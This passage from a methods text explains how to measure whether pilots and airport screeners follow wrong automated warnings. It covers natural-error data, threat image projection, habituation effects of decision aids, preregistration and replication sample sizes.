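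Researchers can measure that rate only in real operations, but they can't plant a false engine warning on a passenger flight. The crew might shut down a healthy engine, and if the other engine then failed, the aircraft would have no thrust. The passengers have not agreed to this risk. Even if the flight ended safely, pilots who learned that their airline planted false warnings would have a reason to hesitate over real ones.

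The alternative is to study errors that occur anyway, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with the software fault at the child welfare hotline. An airline's flight data can show the engine readings and the crew's actions, and a later inspection can establish whether a warning was false. Researchers have already used recorded collision advisories for this kind of study on a larger scale.

For rare errors, the number of flights becomes enormous. If a particular false warning occurs on one flight in 100,000, researchers need records of about 300,000 flights for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one. To estimate how often crews follow the warning to within 10 percentage points, they need about 96 cases:

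0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96/0.10)² ≈ 96

That means 9.6 million flights. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would need 26 years to reach that number. EUROCONTROL's recordings from the busiest part of European airspace include about 122,000 airline flights in two weeks, and traffic at that rate would produce enough cases in roughly three years. The test therefore needs data pooled across airlines. If the warning were false on only one flight in a million, both periods would be ten times longer.

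Natural errors also don't occur at random. False warnings may be concentrated in older aircraft or certain weather. Flight records won't show where the pilots looked, so they are best for estimating how often crews follow wrong messages, while the simulator is better for finding out why.

### Test items in real work

Airport security has a safe way to plant test items during normal work. In threat image projection, a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item, such as a gun or bomb, to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again with the fake item removed, so a real threat in the same bag doesn't escape inspection.

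The best evidence on whether such tests predict real performance comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system planted an image in 2.9 per cent of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

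Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests. A hit rate one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of passing by 1.46, which would raise an average screener's chance from 79 per cent to about 85 per cent. But the method has relative rather than absolute validity, because screeners found planted images more often than real items. One reason may be that some planted images look artificial. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

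The images also became less informative as screeners got better at finding them. In the first half-year, about 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for comparing groups. By the last half-year, 189 were needed because the screeners' hit rates had become so similar. An experiment that gives each crew one wrong message can compare groups of crews, but it can't measure individual performance, so an airline shouldn't use it to identify pilots who need more training.

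The X-ray machines in this study had no automated explosive detection, so the planted images tested the screeners' own performance, not their reliance on an aid. To test omission errors directly in real work, an airport with automated detection could plant items that the software leaves unmarked and compare how often screeners catch them with how often they catch the same items on machines without the software.

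Frequent test items change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. People find rare targets less often than common ones, and airports use planted images partly to keep screeners alert. The test would therefore probably underestimate the error rate in a workplace where the aid almost never fails. Screeners may also wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fictional item.

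Airlines could use the same principle on the ground. For example, flight-planning software could suggest an unsuitable alternate airport to a dispatcher and withdraw the suggestion before anybody acts on the plan. The simulator is the only acceptable place to test wrong cockpit warnings, because responding to one can be dangerous.

### Which effect of the aid to estimate

People change as they use an aid, but most trials don't examine this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision aids. Only 51 examined how repeated use changed the aid's effect, although every trial included people who used the aid more than once. They propose estimating four effects, each comparing decision quality at a given time.

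| Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Global | People who have always had the aid and people who have never had it |
| Immediate | People who have it for the first time and people who have never had it |
| Habituation | People who have always had it and people who have it for the first time |
| Skilling | People who have just lost it after constant use and people who have never had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the effect of habituation. If a new aid first raises the rate of correct decisions by 10 percentage points, but people then stop checking and the rate falls by 15 points, the global effect is −5 points. An afternoon's experiment with an unfamiliar aid mostly measures the immediate effect, so its result could even have the opposite sign from the global effect. A safety regulator needs to know the global effect because airline pilots use the same warning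 systems for years.

The unaided control group is a problem because pilots who fly without an aid in an experiment normally work with one, so they have only just lost it. Comparing them with aided pilots gives the global effect minus the skilling effect. Suppose crews would respond correctly in 80 per cent of cases if they had never had the aid, 60 per cent if they used it constantly, and 70 per cent if they lost it after constant use. The global effect is −20 points and the skilling effect is −10, so the experiment would find a difference of only −10. It would miss half of the harm because the aid had also lowered the control group's performance.

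Mixing aided and unaided decisions causes a different distortion. Wang and Baiocchi model people who agree with an aid more often as they use it more, regardless of whether it is right. If full-time use eventually raises agreement by 20 percentage points, and a trial randomly provides the aid for half of each person's decisions, agreement rises by only 10 points, so the trial understates by 10 points how often full-time users would follow wrong advice. If the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, the trial also understates the gain in correct decisions by 8 points (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2), because agreeing with a good aid usually helps.

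Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design. Some people always have the aid, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. This separates the effects of experience with the aid from other changes over time, such as staff becoming better at their jobs. The design needs many participants, and it suits studies of routine decisions better than tests that rely on a wrong message, which can surprise each crew only once.

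An airline that introduces a new aid in stages could adapt the idea. Randomly chosen crews would start using it a year, six months or a week before the same round of recurrent training, where each would see its first wrong message in the simulator. If the crews' error rate were 25 per cent after a week of use and 50 per cent after a year, researchers would have evidence of habituation that an experiment lasting one afternoon could not provide. They would need 58 crews in each of these two groups to detect that difference. They would also have to analyse separately any crew that had already encountered an error by the aid in service.

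### Committing to a plan in advance

With so many settings, versions and ways to count errors, researchers could easily find some comparison that supports the explanation they favour. To guard against this, they should preregister the study by publishing their hypotheses, sample size, definitions of errors and planned analyses before collecting data. They should also state what counts as looking at a reading and how they will treat crews who guess the purpose of the experiment. They can still run other analyses if they label the results as exploratory.

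The plan also has to define a successful replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. Of these claims, 151 (55 per cent) produced a significant result with the same pattern as the original. The share of papers that replicated ranged from 29 to 75 per cent, depending on which of 13 criteria of success was used. For the engine experiment, one criterion might be that having to look up the readings increases errors in the full-mission simulation, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. A separate criterion could require this increase to be within 10 points of the increase on the desktop, because an effect can keep its direction but change in size.

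Effects also tend to shrink in replications. In that project, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage was to be expected, because the project selected only positive findings, which chance tends to exaggerate. The claims came from fields such as psychology, economics and education, so the same shrinkage may not apply to research on pilots. But small experiments with striking results are a risky basis for choosing a sample size. If the difference between 75 and 25 per cent in the bird strike simulation shrank in the same proportion, the true rates would be about 60 and 40 per cent. Researchers would then need 97 crews per group, and an experiment with 15 per group would detect the difference less than one time in five.
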